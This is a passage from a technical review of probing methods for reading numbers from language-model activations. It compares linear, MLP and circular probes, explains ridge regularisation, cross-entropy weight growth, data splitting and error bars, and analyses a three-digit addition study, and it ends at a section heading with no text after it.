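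Alternatively, the network may not have computed the number at all, and the probe may be computing it from the inputs. Addition shows how little this takes. Suppose that the activation at the equals sign holds the tens digits a₂ and b₂ and the units digits a₃ and b₃ of the two operands, each as an exact magnitude along its own direction, and nothing about their sum. The tens digit of the sum is

a₂ + b₂ + c − 10c′

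where c is the carry from the units column and c′ is the carry into the hundreds column. Two ReLU units compute each carry:

c = ReLU(a₃ + b₃ − 9) − ReLU(a₃ + b₃ − 10)

c′ = ReLU(s − 99) − ReLU(s − 100), with s = 10(a₂ + b₂) + a₃ + b₃

One more unit computes a₂ + b₂, so five units can add this column. For 327 + 471 they return 9 + 0 − 0 = 9, and for 329 + 471 they return 9 + 1 − 10 = 0. A probe with 512 units has more than enough capacity to do this addition itself, so its success would not show that the language model had done it.

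*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives a clear example of a probe computing a quantity itself instead of reading it from the activations. The paper studies PatchTST, a forecasting model that cuts a series into patches of 16 values. The model first applies a linear map to each patch and adds a constant for the patch's position, so the first activations hold the normalised values without any nonlinear processing. Variance depends on the squares of those values, which a linear probe cannot compute. Linear regression on these activations predicted the variance with an R² of at most 0.15 on seven of eight datasets and 0.50 on the eighth.

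Kim and Kim also trained probes to sort patches into four equal groups by variance, by roughness and by the evenness of their frequency spectrum. Linear probes on the first activations were right 27.7% to 54.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An MLP probe already reached its maximum accuracy there, before the network had done any nonlinear processing. They therefore relied on linear probes, whose accuracy rose by an average of 26.7 percentage points over the first layer. Linear probes suit PatchTST because its forecast is a linear function of its final activations.

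To check whether an MLP probe is computing an arithmetic answer itself, a researcher can train the same kind of probe at the earliest layer where information about both operands has reached the probed position. If the probe can already predict the answer there, its success at later layers is poor evidence that the network computed the answer in between.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (Garg and Shani, 2026) found a similar gain in the early layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Garg and Shani changed one spatial relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and tested whether a probe trained on the original captions could predict the new relation. At layer 2, accuracy above chance rose from 0.045 with logistic regression to 0.214 with an MLP that had two hidden layers. The gain had disappeared by layer 10. The same MLP scored 0.218 when given only the number of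 times each word occurred in the caption, so the early gain may have come from recognising words.

### What a tie leaves open

A tie between an MLP probe and a linear one does not establish that the code is linear. Zhu and colleagues drew roughly that conclusion from a tie on log₂ of the number, but reading the last digits barely improves the score on that target. The same problem arises without logarithms, as a calculation for the numbers 0 to 999 shows.

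Suppose the activations hold a noisy magnitude with a typical error of 2.9 and, separately, an exact periodic code for the units digit. A linear probe that reads only the magnitude has an R² of 0.9999, and its rounded reading is exactly right 14% of the time. A nonlinear probe could choose the number nearest to that magnitude that ends in the correct digit. It would be exactly right 92% of the time, because it fails only when the magnitude is off by more than 5. Its R² would still be 0.9999, because its errors, though far fewer, would nearly all be errors of 10.

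| Probe | R² | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude only | 0.9999 | 14% |
| Magnitude and units digit | 0.9999 | 92% |

A researcher who compared only R² would conclude that the probes perform equally well. Training an MLP on squared error also provides only a weak signal toward the better solution, since the possible reduction in loss is tiny compared with the variance of the numbers. A separate probe trained with cross-entropy to predict the units digit would be optimized only for that digit.

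A tie can also result from too little training data, since an MLP may need more examples to find a folded arrangement. A tie is more informative if the same MLP, trained on the same number of examples, succeeds on a target known to need a nonlinear readout. Even then, the tie supports a claim only about the target on which the two probes tied.

### Reading a forecast before the model writes it

The design of the target can matter as much as the hidden layer. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether a probe can read the number a language model is about to generate. They gave Llama-2-7B a time series written as text and joined the final token's activations from the last eight layers into a 32,768-entry vector. For each series, they collected the model's greedy prediction, made by choosing the most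 likely token at each step, and 100 random samples. The probes predicted the greedy prediction and the mean and median of the samples.

Piskorz and colleagues divided the task between two networks to keep the largest numbers from dominating the squared error. One classifies the number by its order of magnitude m, the exponent of the largest power of ten that doesn't exceed its absolute value. The other predicts the number divided by 10ᵐ. For example, 0.037 is in class m = −2 and has a scaled value of 3.7. The final prediction combines the three most likely classes, weighted by their probabilities.

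They compared this design with a plain MLP that had one hidden layer of 512 units and was trained with and without a logarithmic scale. Both designs had the same hidden size, and the default units were GELUs, a smooth variant of the ReLU. The comparison used the dataset with the narrowest range, from −1 to 1. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Target | Order of magnitude first | Plain MLP, log scale | Plain MLP, no log scale |
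|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy prediction | 0.0150 | 0.0400 | 0.0255 |
| Mean of samples | 0.0061 | 0.0091 | 0.0092 |
| Median of samples | 0.0058 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |

The two-part probe's squared error was 41%, 33% and 42% lower than the better plain MLP's, so its root-mean-square error was 23%, 18% and 24% lower. The difference looks smaller still in R². For the mean of the samples, always predicting the average gives a squared error of 0.260, so R² rises from about 0.965 with the plain MLP to 0.977 with the two-part probe.

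Piskorz and colleagues conclude that a negative result may reflect the probe's design rather than missing information. Their results support this, since the two-part probe read information that the plain MLP missed in the same activations. Predicting the order of magnitude first may not explain the whole improvement, because the two-part probe also has two networks and about twice as many parameters. The comparison had no linear probe, so it doesn't measure how much the hidden layer contributed.

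The probes may also have done some forecasting themselves, since the activations contain information about earlier values in the series. Simple forecasts were much less accurate than the probes, though. Using the average of each series to predict the mean of the samples gave a squared error of 0.035, nearly six times that of the two-part probe. The probes were therefore not just averaging the series, but they may still have computed a more capable forecast.

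### When the hidden layer adds little or hurts

An MLP probe can compute the same function as a linear probe on the data. If a hidden unit's bias is large enough, its input stays positive on every example, and the ReLU leaves that input unchanged. So if an MLP with enough units does worse than a linear probe on held-out data, the cause is its training, not a lack of information in the activations.

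Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, found that a one-hidden-layer MLP predicted a numeric target less accurately than ridge regression. The target was how often a language model solves a given problem, and they used the predictions to stabilise reinforcement learning. The probes took as input averaged activations from the end of the prompt and the end of the model's reasoning, together with measures of the model's uncertainty. Ridge regression had a mean absolute error of 0.124 and a correlation of 0.834 with the measured success rates, compared with 0.154 and 0.778 for an MLP with 512 ReLU units. No deeper MLP had a higher correlation than ridge regression. Noise in the labels may explain part of this, because each label is the average of a limited number of attempts marked 0 or 1, and a flexible probe can fit the chance variation.

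*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that an MLP probe with 256 ReLU units lost more accuracy than a linear probe when the model reasoned at length. Both probes predicted success rates before the model started its answer. The paper suggests that the information may have become less accessible, rather than just nonlinear. But the linear probe still recovered more of that information, so the MLP's extra loss must come from how it was fitted and is weak evidence about what the activations contain.

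Evidence from yes-or-no targets is similar. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes for detecting false answers in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two languages. It measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. The MLP did better in 10 of 18 comparisons, by at most 0.030. In its worst comparison, Mistral on Hinglish, the MLP had an AUC of 0.699, while the linear probe had 0.893.

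*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested whether probes could identify true medical statements. An MLP with 128 ReLU units raised AUC by an average of 0.037 over a linear probe, but only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style showed a gain with non-overlapping confidence intervals. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) also found that nonlinear probes were more accurate for directions and angles, but the differences between models and layers followed the same pattern as with linear probes.

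An MLP probe occasionally finds information that simpler readouts miss. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried to read a task's answer from activations in 72 combinations of model and task. The model's own output weights worked in 61 of them, a learned rescaling of the activation in one more, and an MLP probe in another five. None of these methods worked in the remaining five. The MLP also appeared to succeed on a task about the colours of objects, but the researchers rejected that result because the probe did at least as well on a control task with arbitrary labels.

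### A test on impossible statistics

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) used an MLP probe to check whether a linear probe had missed a nonlinear signal. They showed language models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a quantity. One source supported its estimate with statistics that were either plausible or impossible. In one impossible example, the source gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from data on 2,400 customer accounts. A correct interval would be about 73.3% to 76.7%.

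Pradhan and Goley trained probes to separate valid from impossible statistics in conversations about venture capital, marketing and public health. They trained each probe on one field and tested it on another, which gives six pairs of training and test fields. They used activations at the last prompt token in Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Their linear probe used the direction from the average activation of one class to the average of the other, and their MLP had 256 ReLU units.

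The positive control was to train the same probes to distinguish suitable statistical methods from jargon that didn't fit the problem. The table gives the AUC at layer 8, averaged over the six pairs.

| Model | Target | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Valid or impossible statistics | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | Suitable or unsuitable method | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Valid or impossible statistics | 0.56 | 0.55 |
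| OLMo 3.1 32B | Suitable or unsuitable method | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Neither probe found a signal of numeric validity that transferred from one field to another. The positive control makes this result more convincing, because the MLP could find a transferable signal when a strong one existed. Pradhan and Goley conclude that an overly simple probe does not explain the failure.

The MLP also did worse than the linear probe on the control in both models. An MLP that loses 0.16 AUC on a strong signal could easily miss a faint one. The researchers report MLP results only at layer 8, which they chose because the linear probe for methods transferred best there. They did test the linear probe for validity at all 64 layers, and its AUC never exceeded 0.60.

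The result was very different within a single field, where a probe for the venture-capital conversations reached an AUC of 0.995 in OLMo. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model had checked the statistics, because the valid and impossible versions differed in fixed strings of digits. For example, the public-health messages always contained a correlation of 0.71 in the valid version and 0.97 in the impossible one. A probe could tell the versions apart by recognising these digits, which would not help in another field.

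A probe trained on one field can also learn the wrong direction for another. When the models' input was a statistical claim on its own, linear probes trained on public health separated the venture-capital claims perfectly, but with the labels reversed. A hidden layer can't correct this, because the public-health examples contain no information about how activations correspond to labels in venture capital.

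## Regularisation, training and sample size

A probe's accuracy depends on how a researcher fits and tests it as well as on what the activations contain. The activations of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries. For ten digits, that gives the three probes these parameter counts:

| Probe | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 2,304 + 1 | 2,305 |
| Softmax | 10 × (2,304 + 1) | 23,050 |
| MLP with 512 hidden units | 512 × (2,304 + 1) + 10 × (512 + 1) | 1,185,290 |

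Sun and colleagues used 560 additions for training. At that sample size, the regression probe has about four parameters per example, the softmax probe has 41 and the MLP probe has more than 2,000.

### Why training accuracy may mean nothing

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. A linear classifier can separate N points in d dimensions into any two classes if N is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, which means roughly that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on.

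Adding an extra entry of 1 to every activation gives N linearly independent vectors, so the equations w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ have a solution for any targets yᵢ, including an arbitrary list of +1s and −1s. By the same argument, a regression probe can fit any list of numbers exactly, and a softmax probe can give every training example a score of 1 for its own label and 0 for the rest. With 560 examples and 2,304 dimensions, all the probes can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on random labels.

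For N points in d dimensions, the share of two-class labellings that a linear classifier can fit equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads. With 2,304 dimensions, this share is 99.9% for 4,400 points, exactly one half for 4,610, and less than one in ten million for 5,000. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models check arithmetic, trained its linear probes on 4,000 activations per layer and token position. That is a large set for this field, but a linear classifier in 2,304 dimensions could still fit almost any two-class labelling of it.

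### What the ridge penalty does

The ridge penalty limits this freedom. Setting the derivative of the penalised squared error to zero gives

−2Xᵀ(y − Xw) + 2λw = 0, and therefore (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy

A singular value decomposition writes the centred activations as X = Σᵢ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The vᵢ are perpendicular unit directions in activation space, the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per example, and the sᵢ are the singular values. Since XᵀXvᵢ = sᵢ²vᵢ, the equation splits into a separate one for each direction, and the weight along vᵢ is

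vᵢ · w = [sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + λ)] × (uᵢ · y) / sᵢ

The last factor, (uᵢ · y)/sᵢ, is the weight without a penalty, and the bracketed factor is the fraction of that weight that remains with the penalty. Because sᵢ² is the number of examples times the variance of the activations along the direction, the effect of λ depends on both.

| Examples | Standard deviation along the direction | s² | λ | Share of the weight kept |
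|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 | 1 | 7,200 | 0.1 | 99.999% |
| 7,200 | 0.02 | 2.88 | 0.1 | 97% |
| 560 | 0.02 | 0.224 | 0.1 | 69% |
| 203 | 1 | 203 | 100 | 67% |
| 203 | 10 | 20,300 | 100 | 99.5% |

Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0.1 with 7,200 training problems, and Ge and colleagues used λ = 100 with 203. The second penalty is a thousand times larger but has almost no effect on a strong direction. λ = 0.1 shrinks a weak direction in the third row about as much as λ = 100 does in the fourth row.

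Weak directions can matter a lot for reading digits. If the coordinate that alternates between even and odd digits is only ±0.02, as in the earlier example, the third row applies. The probe keeps 69% of the weight on that coordinate, so every reading is off by 0.15. That leaves a margin of 0.35 for noise before a reading rounds to the wrong digit.

Shrinking a weight makes sense when noise affects its estimate. Let β be the true weight along a direction and σ² the variance of the noise in the targets. If the probe keeps a share f of the unpenalised weight, its expected squared error is

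(1 − f)²β² + f²σ²/s²

This is smallest at f = s²/(s² + σ²/β²), which is the ridge factor with λ = σ²/β². The best λ is therefore large for noisy targets and small for directions with a large true weight. Researchers don't know σ or β in advance, and β differs between directions, so they have to find a compromise value of λ by trial.

The penalty matters most when the number of examples, N, is close to the number of dimensions, d. Some singular values of the activation matrix are then nearly zero, and the unpenalised solution divides by them. For normally distributed activations, the expected squared error of unpenalised least squares on new data is about 1 + d/(N − d − 1) times the noise variance. With 2,304 dimensions, this factor is 1.1 for 23,000 examples, 2 for 4,610 and about 25 for 2,400.

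The fixed number of examples may be part of the reason why LLaMA-2-13B did no better than LLaMA-2-7B in Zhu and colleagues' paper. With 7,200 examples and a negligible penalty, the multiple is 2.3 for the 7B model, whose activations have 4,096 entries, and 3.5 for the 13B model, whose activations have 5,120. The typical error from noise would be about 22% larger in the 13B model even if it encoded numbers equally well.

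### Scaling the activations and choosing λ

Multiplying every activation by 10 lets the probe make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, which cuts the L2 penalty by a factor of 100. The size of activations varies between models and usually grows from layer to layer, so the same λ constrains the probe more in some layers than in others. Rescaling the targets doesn't change the strength of the constraint, because the weights and errors scale by the same factor.

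Standardising each entry, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removes most of this dependence. Both values come from the training set and are applied unchanged to the test set. Ge and colleagues did this, as did Dalton. The drawback is that an entry that varies only slightly and holds only noise is scaled up to match the others. Dividing all entries by one common factor preserves their relative sizes and still makes λ comparable between layers.

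Programs also define the strength of the penalty differently. The formula above adds up the squared errors, whereas many neural-network programs average them. With 560 examples, λ = 0.1 with averaged errors is equivalent to λ = 56 with summed errors. Logistic regression in scikit-learn uses an inverse strength C, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty.

Cross-validation chooses λ from the data. The researcher divides the training set into parts, fits the probe with each candidate λ on all parts but one, and measures the error on the part left out. After repeating this for every part, the researcher picks the λ with the lowest average error and refits the probe on the whole training set. For ridge regression, leaving out one example at a time requires no refitting, because the error on the left-out example i is eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where eᵢ is its error when the probe is fitted to all the examples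 and hᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used this shortcut to choose among 29 values of λ from 0.01 to 100,000. Its probes predicted targets such as the year a historical figure died from the activations at the end of the person's name. A grid this wide is sensible because the right λ varies so much. If several prompts contain the same number, though, leaving out one example at a time keeps near-copies of it in the training set, and cross-validation picks too small a λ.

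### Settings in published number probes

| Study | Training examples per probe | Penalty | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 7,200 problems | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | Problems |
| Levy and Geva | 1,800 numbers | None | Numbers |
| Sun and colleagues | 560 additions | Ridge, λ = 0.1, for the regression probe | Additions |
| Ge and colleagues | 203 problems | Ridge, λ = 100, standardised | Problems |
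| Dalton | 125 to 192 problems | Logistic, C = 1, standardised | Problems |
| Barenholtz | About 29,000 people | Ridge, λ by cross-validation | People, and whole periods |

Levy and Geva's circular probes had 4,096 weights for each coordinate but were trained on only 1,800 examples, so without a penalty infinitely many solutions fit the training data perfectly. Standard least-squares solvers return the one with the shortest weight vector, the solution ridge regression also approaches as λ goes to zero. The probes still read most of the held-out numbers correctly, so a probe can fit its training set perfectly and still work on new data.

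Adding input dimensions can make a probe worse when training examples are scarce. Ge and colleagues' probe for the final answer reached a correlation of 0.89 with the first register alone, but 0.85 with all four. The four registers include the first, so the drop must come from fitting four times as many weights to 203 problems, or from chance in a test set of 51.

Barenholtz tested the effect of the number of dimensions by reducing the activations to their 300 main directions of variation. For Llama-2-7B, this lowered R² for the year of death only from 0.78 to 0.76. The same reduction is riskier when probing for digits, because a direction that carries the units digit may account for too little variation to be among the 300.

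Evidence from outside arithmetic suggests that the number of training examples can matter more than the penalty. *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* (Yi, Bruno and colleagues, 2022) tested whether probes on BERT, an early language model, could tell which of 343 verbs fit a construction like "sprayed the wall with paint". Changing the penalty, the number of input dimensions or the size of the hidden layers left accuracy between 98.3% and 99.1%. Cutting the training set to a tenth, about 26 verbs, reduced the linear probe's accuracy from 98.8% to 86.9%, compared with 71% for always answering "no".

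A researcher can check whether a number probe has enough data by training it on a quarter, a half and all of the examples. If accuracy is still rising at the full size, a low score may only mean that the training set is too small.

### Cross-entropy on separable data

When a probe can classify every training example correctly, training with cross-entropy, unlike squared error, makes the weights grow without limit. Suppose a binary probe does this, and let m be an example's margin, the correct label's score minus the other label's. The loss on that example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.31 for m = 1, 0.0067 for m = 5 and 0.000045 for m = 10. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so no finite set of weights is best and training never finishes.

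Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a logistic probe can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent turns its weights towards the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Each example influences the weights in proportion to the probability that the probe still gives to the wrong label, which is roughly e⁻ᵐ for an example with margin m. An example with a margin of 10 has 7.4 times as much influence as one with a margin of 12. After the weights have doubled, the margins are 20 and 24 and the ratio is 55. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary have much influence.

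The growth is slow because the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so ten times as many steps add only about 2.3 to the smallest margin. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but Adam, a popular optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, can end up at a different separator.

This growth has little effect on a probe's accuracy, since multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change which is highest, but it distorts the probabilities. A held-out example with a margin of −1 has a loss of 1.3. After a tenfold increase in the weights, its loss is 10, although the predicted class is the same. Held-out cross-entropy can therefore get steadily worse while accuracy stays the same, which makes it a poor basis for comparing probes unless something stops the growth.

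Weight decay is one way to do that. It adds λ‖w‖² to the loss, so a gradient step with step size η becomes

w ← (1 − 2ηλ)w − η∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the original loss. Each step first shrinks the weights by a small percentage, and the growth ends when the shrinking and the gradient balance. The penalised loss has a single best solution. As λ goes to zero, the direction of that solution approaches the maximum-margin separator as well.

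A penalty that looks substantial may still allow a perfect fit. Dalton's carry probes used C = 1 on 4,096 standardised entries. If those entries varied independently, the weights would satisfy w = Σ(1 − pᵢ)yᵢxᵢ, where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and pᵢ is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The squared length of an activation would be about 4,096 and different activations would be nearly perpendicular, so each margin would be about 4,096 × (1 − p). Solving for the margin gives roughly 6.4, so the probe would give a probability of 99.8% to the correct label of every training example, even if the labels were random. Real entries are correlated, which leaves the probe less freedom to fit the labels, but a stronger penalty might still have improved the modest accuracy of these probes. Dalton fixed the penalty before looking at the test results, so it was not tuned on them.

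Early stopping limits the weights by ending the training. The researcher measures the loss on a separate validation set after every pass through the data and keeps the weights from the pass where it was lowest. Linear regression shows what this does. If gradient descent starts from zero and minimises half the summed squared error, then after t steps the weight along a direction has reached a share

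1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ

of its unpenalised value. Take η = 0.001 and the 560 examples from before. A direction with a standard deviation of 1 has s² = 560 and is 99.97% complete after ten steps. The weak alternating coordinate, with s² = 0.224, needs about 3,100 steps to get halfway and is 89% complete after 10,000. Stopping early thus resembles a ridge penalty, and it too removes the weak directions first. A regression stopped after a hundred steps could miss a digit that the same probe would read after longer training.

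### Extra choices for the MLP probe

For activations with 2,304 entries and ten output scores, each hidden unit adds 2,315 parameters, so even a probe with 64 units has about 148,000. The number of units is better thought of as a limit on how many bends the probe's function can have. A sensible procedure is to try several sizes and choose the smallest whose validation accuracy is close to the best. Some researchers also use selectivity to choose the size.

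Dropout is another form of regularisation. At every training step it sets each hidden unit's output to zero with probability q, often between 0.1 and 0.5, so the probe can't rely on any single unit. It divides the remaining outputs by 1 − q to keep the average output the same. At test time all units are active.

Dropout can make exact arithmetic harder to learn. In the nineteen-unit construction for the units digit, the first unit supplies the number and the others subtract the tens. If dropout removes the first unit, the output for 98 is −90 instead of 8, before the rescaling. A probe trained with dropout would need many redundant copies of every unit to learn such a function, so if it fails under heavy dropout, that is only weak evidence that the digit is unreadable.

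An MLP probe's result also depends on the random seed, which determines the initial weights, the order of the examples and the units that dropout removes. Researchers should therefore train several probes with different seeds and report the average and spread of the results. Picking the seed with the highest test accuracy would inflate the result.

### Splitting the data

All prompts that share a number or a problem should be on the same side of the train/test split. If "327+471=" is in the training set, testing on "What is 327 plus 471?" or "471+327=" mainly measures whether the probe recognises the pair. The risk is greatest in studies that use several wordings, such as *The Validation Gap*, which used eight templates. Ge and colleagues had up to four activations from the same calculation and kept them all on one side.

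A stricter split holds out whole ranges of values. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods by year of death and tested a probe on each period after training it on the other four. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.78 with random splits to 0.19 with held-out periods.

| Period held out | Median error, years |
|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 108 |
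| 1600 to 1814 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 337 |
| Random split | 101 |

Most of the increase in error is at the two ends, where the probe must predict years outside the range of its training data. In the middle periods, its typical error is close to that with a random split. Similarly, a number probe that fails on a held-out range at the end of the scale may be failing only at extrapolation, so researchers should also hold out a range from the middle.

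Classes need balancing because some digits of a sum are much more common than others. Among all ordered pairs of three-digit numbers whose sum is below 1,000, the hundreds digit of the sum is 9 in 23.4% of cases and 2 in 1.6%. A random sample of 560 pairs would contain about 131 sums with a hundreds digit of 9 and about 9 with a hundreds digit of 2. A probe that always predicted 9 would score nearly twice the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight digits. Researchers can sample equal numbers of each digit, as Sun and colleagues did, or give rare digits more weight in the loss, as Dalton did. Calculating accuracy for each digit and then averaging also prevents the common digits from dominating the score.

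Choosing a layer also requires separate data, because selecting the layer with the highest test score inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose probes at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B had a true accuracy of 92% and made independent errors. On 240 test cases, the best probe would score about 95% on average. The inflation is smaller in practice, because the probes are tested on the same cases and their errors are therefore not independent.

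Barenholtz avoided choosing the layer on the test set by setting aside a fifth of the training data and choosing the layer with the highest R² there. Barenholtz then refitted the probe on all the training data and scored it once on the test set. Dalton instead reported results for every layer. Either approach is fine, and one of them is also needed for the penalty, the hidden size and the stopping point.

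### Error bars

If a probe is correct on a proportion p of n independent test cases, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. For 92% accuracy on 240 cases, the interval is ±3.4 percentage points. With 1,000 cases it would be ±1.7, and ±1 would take about 2,800 cases.

The simple formula for a confidence interval is unreliable for small samples and accuracies near 100%. The Wilson interval handles such cases better. Ge and colleagues' probe for the sign of the answer was right in 48 of 51 cases (94.1%), which gives a Wilson interval of 84% to 98%. One register alone scored 96.1%, but that is only one more problem correct.

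Two probes can be compared more precisely on the same test cases, because only the cases where exactly one probe is right affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that, of 240 cases, only the MLP probe is right in nine and only the softmax probe is right in three. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±2.8, whereas treating the two scores as independent would give about ±4.9. Even so, if the probes were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time.

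All these figures assume independent cases. If the 240 prompts were four wordings of 60 additions, and the probe always got the four wordings of an addition all right or all wrong, the margin at 92% would double to ±6.9 points. Dalton accounted for this kind of dependence by bootstrapping over problems, repeatedly drawing a random sample of whole problems with replacement and recalculating the accuracy. Barenholtz did the same with whole countries and centuries. Neither method includes the variation between random seeds, which adds further uncertainty for an MLP probe.

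## The three probes compared on three-digit addition

In the most direct comparison of these probes, Sun and colleagues trained regression, softmax, MLP and circular probes on the same activations from addition problems. The regression probe failed, while the other three performed almost equally well. The reported failure is worse than the obvious explanation, a circular code for digits, predicts on this dataset.

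### The design

The model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, with two solved additions in the prompt. All the probes read the hundreds digit at the equals sign. Sun and colleagues ran 319,972 of the 320,400 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000. Gemma got 3,329 wrong, or 1.04%. All but one of the wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit, while 66% had a wrong tens digit and 16% a wrong units digit.

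Sun and colleagues drew 100 additions for each hundreds digit from 2 to 9, with right and wrong answers in about equal numbers. A random sample of 800 additions would contain only about eight errors. They balanced the digits the model wrote, so the true digits may be less evenly spread. They trained every probe on 560 of the additions for 10,000 passes at each of the 26 layers, and tested it on the other 240.

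| Probe | Weights | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 2,305 | Squared error, ridge penalty with λ = 0.1 |
| Softmax | 23,040 | Cross-entropy |
| MLP, 512 hidden units | 1,185,290 | Cross-entropy |
| Circular | 4,608 | Distance between the reading and the digit |

This probe learns the cosine and sine weight vectors together from the error in the final reading, whereas Levy and Geva fitted their circular probe's cosine and sine separately.

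### Three probes at about 92%

For the digit the model was about to write, the accuracy of the softmax, MLP and circular probes rose with depth and levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five layers. For the true digit, they also ended above 90%. The regression's accuracy stayed low at every layer for both labels. Random guessing among eight digits would give 12.5%.

The two labels differ in about half the cases, so a probe that read only the model's output would score about 50% on the true digit. To exceed 90% overall, a probe must find the true digit in at least 80% of the additions the model got wrong. The activation therefore contains either the right digit or enough information to work it out, even when the model outputs a different one.

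The 92% accuracy for the model's output probably reflects too little training data. After the last layer, Gemma rescales the activation and computes one linear score per token. If it always picks the most likely token, it writes the digit with the highest score. This readout is a softmax probe without constants, so some set of weights would read the output from the last layer with 100% accuracy, but training on 560 examples didn't find it.

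Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer with more data in *The Shape of Addition*. They took activations from the last layer of Qwen3-4B during 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. Softmax probes predicted the fifth digit of the model's answer with 98.8% accuracy and the fifth digit of the correct answer with 94.9%.

### What the near-tie supports

The softmax and MLP probes did about equally well, so a hidden layer made no large difference for this digit at this sample size. With 240 test cases, an accuracy of 92% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, and each digit has only about 30 test cases. An advantage of two or three points for either probe could easily go unnoticed. The MLP may also have needed more than 560 examples to show an advantage.

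The tie provides little information about how the digits are arranged. If each of the eight digits forms its own tight cluster, linear scores can separate them whether they are arranged in a line, in a circle or at random, because picking the nearest cluster centre takes only one linear score per digit. Fu and colleagues note that a probe with T classes tests separability in T − 1 dimensions, while a circular probe tests it in two. The circular probe's result is therefore more informative here.

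In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers on three-digit addition and probed them at the equals sign. Linear classifiers could read only the first output digit in models that write one digit at a time, but all three digits in models that write the whole number as one token. MLP and circular probes gave qualitatively the same results.

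### Is the digit on a circle?

The circular probe matched the softmax probe with a fifth of the weights, which Sun and colleagues take as support for a circular code. When they plotted the main directions of variation, the digits formed a ring at layer 25 but showed no clear separation at layer 15.

The circular probe's accuracy rules out the possibility that the activations hold the number only as a position along a line. Seen from any point, a straight line covers less than 180°, which is less than five digits on the probe's scale, so the probe could get at most six of the eight digits right, or 75%.

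The circular probe's success doesn't rule out a separate direction for each digit, because a circular probe can read that layout too. But a regression could also read it, by giving each direction its digit's value. The case for a circle therefore depends on both the circular probe's success and the regression's failure.

How badly should a regression do on a circle? With all ten digits it gets 10% right, as calculated earlier. But the sums in this dataset start only with 2 to 9, so the jump from 9 back to 0 never occurs and the digits cover an open arc of 252°. The best linear fit to a digit k on that arc is

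5.5 + 2.79 sin(36°(k − 5.5))

This has an R² of 0.89 and rounds to the correct value for four of the eight digits (3, 5, 6 and 8). If the coordinates had just enough noise to limit the circular probe to 92% accuracy, a well-fitted regression would still be right about 43% of the time. If the eight digits were instead spaced 45° apart around the whole circle, the regression would get three of the eight right without noise.

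Sun and colleagues report instead that the regression recovered no meaningful information at any layer. A circle can explain why the regression did worse than the other probes, but probably not why it did that badly.

Later studies also cast doubt on a plain circle. In Wen and colleagues' two-dimensional UMAP of Qwen3-4B's activations, the digits lie in order from 0 to 9, but 0 and 9 are far apart, whereas on a circle they would be neighbours. UMAP preserves neighbours better than long distances, so the gap on its own is weak evidence. Wen and colleagues also found signs of a break between 9 and 0 when they measured distances in the full activation space. Whether the circle closes can't be determined from Sun and colleagues' data, because the digits 0 and 1 are missing.

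Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, statistically compared six named shapes and a smooth curve, fitting them to each quantity. They used activations at the equals sign from two-digit additions and multiplications in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the value, came out best in 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons. A torus, which combines two circles with different periods, came out best in 230, and a plain circle in only four.

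A circle could still be a good approximation. It is a special case of the ribbon, and when a comparison uses thousands of additions, even a slight deviation from a circle is enough to favour the ribbon. Kumar and colleagues also tested whether each shape belonged to the quantity itself or was inherited from related quantities, such as the operands. They classified the shape as inherited in all 217 tests on answer digits and carries. For some answer digits, the method was likely to give this result anyway, because related quantities determine them completely. Still, a ring of hundreds digits may also come from something other than the finished answer.

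### Other reasons for the regression's failure

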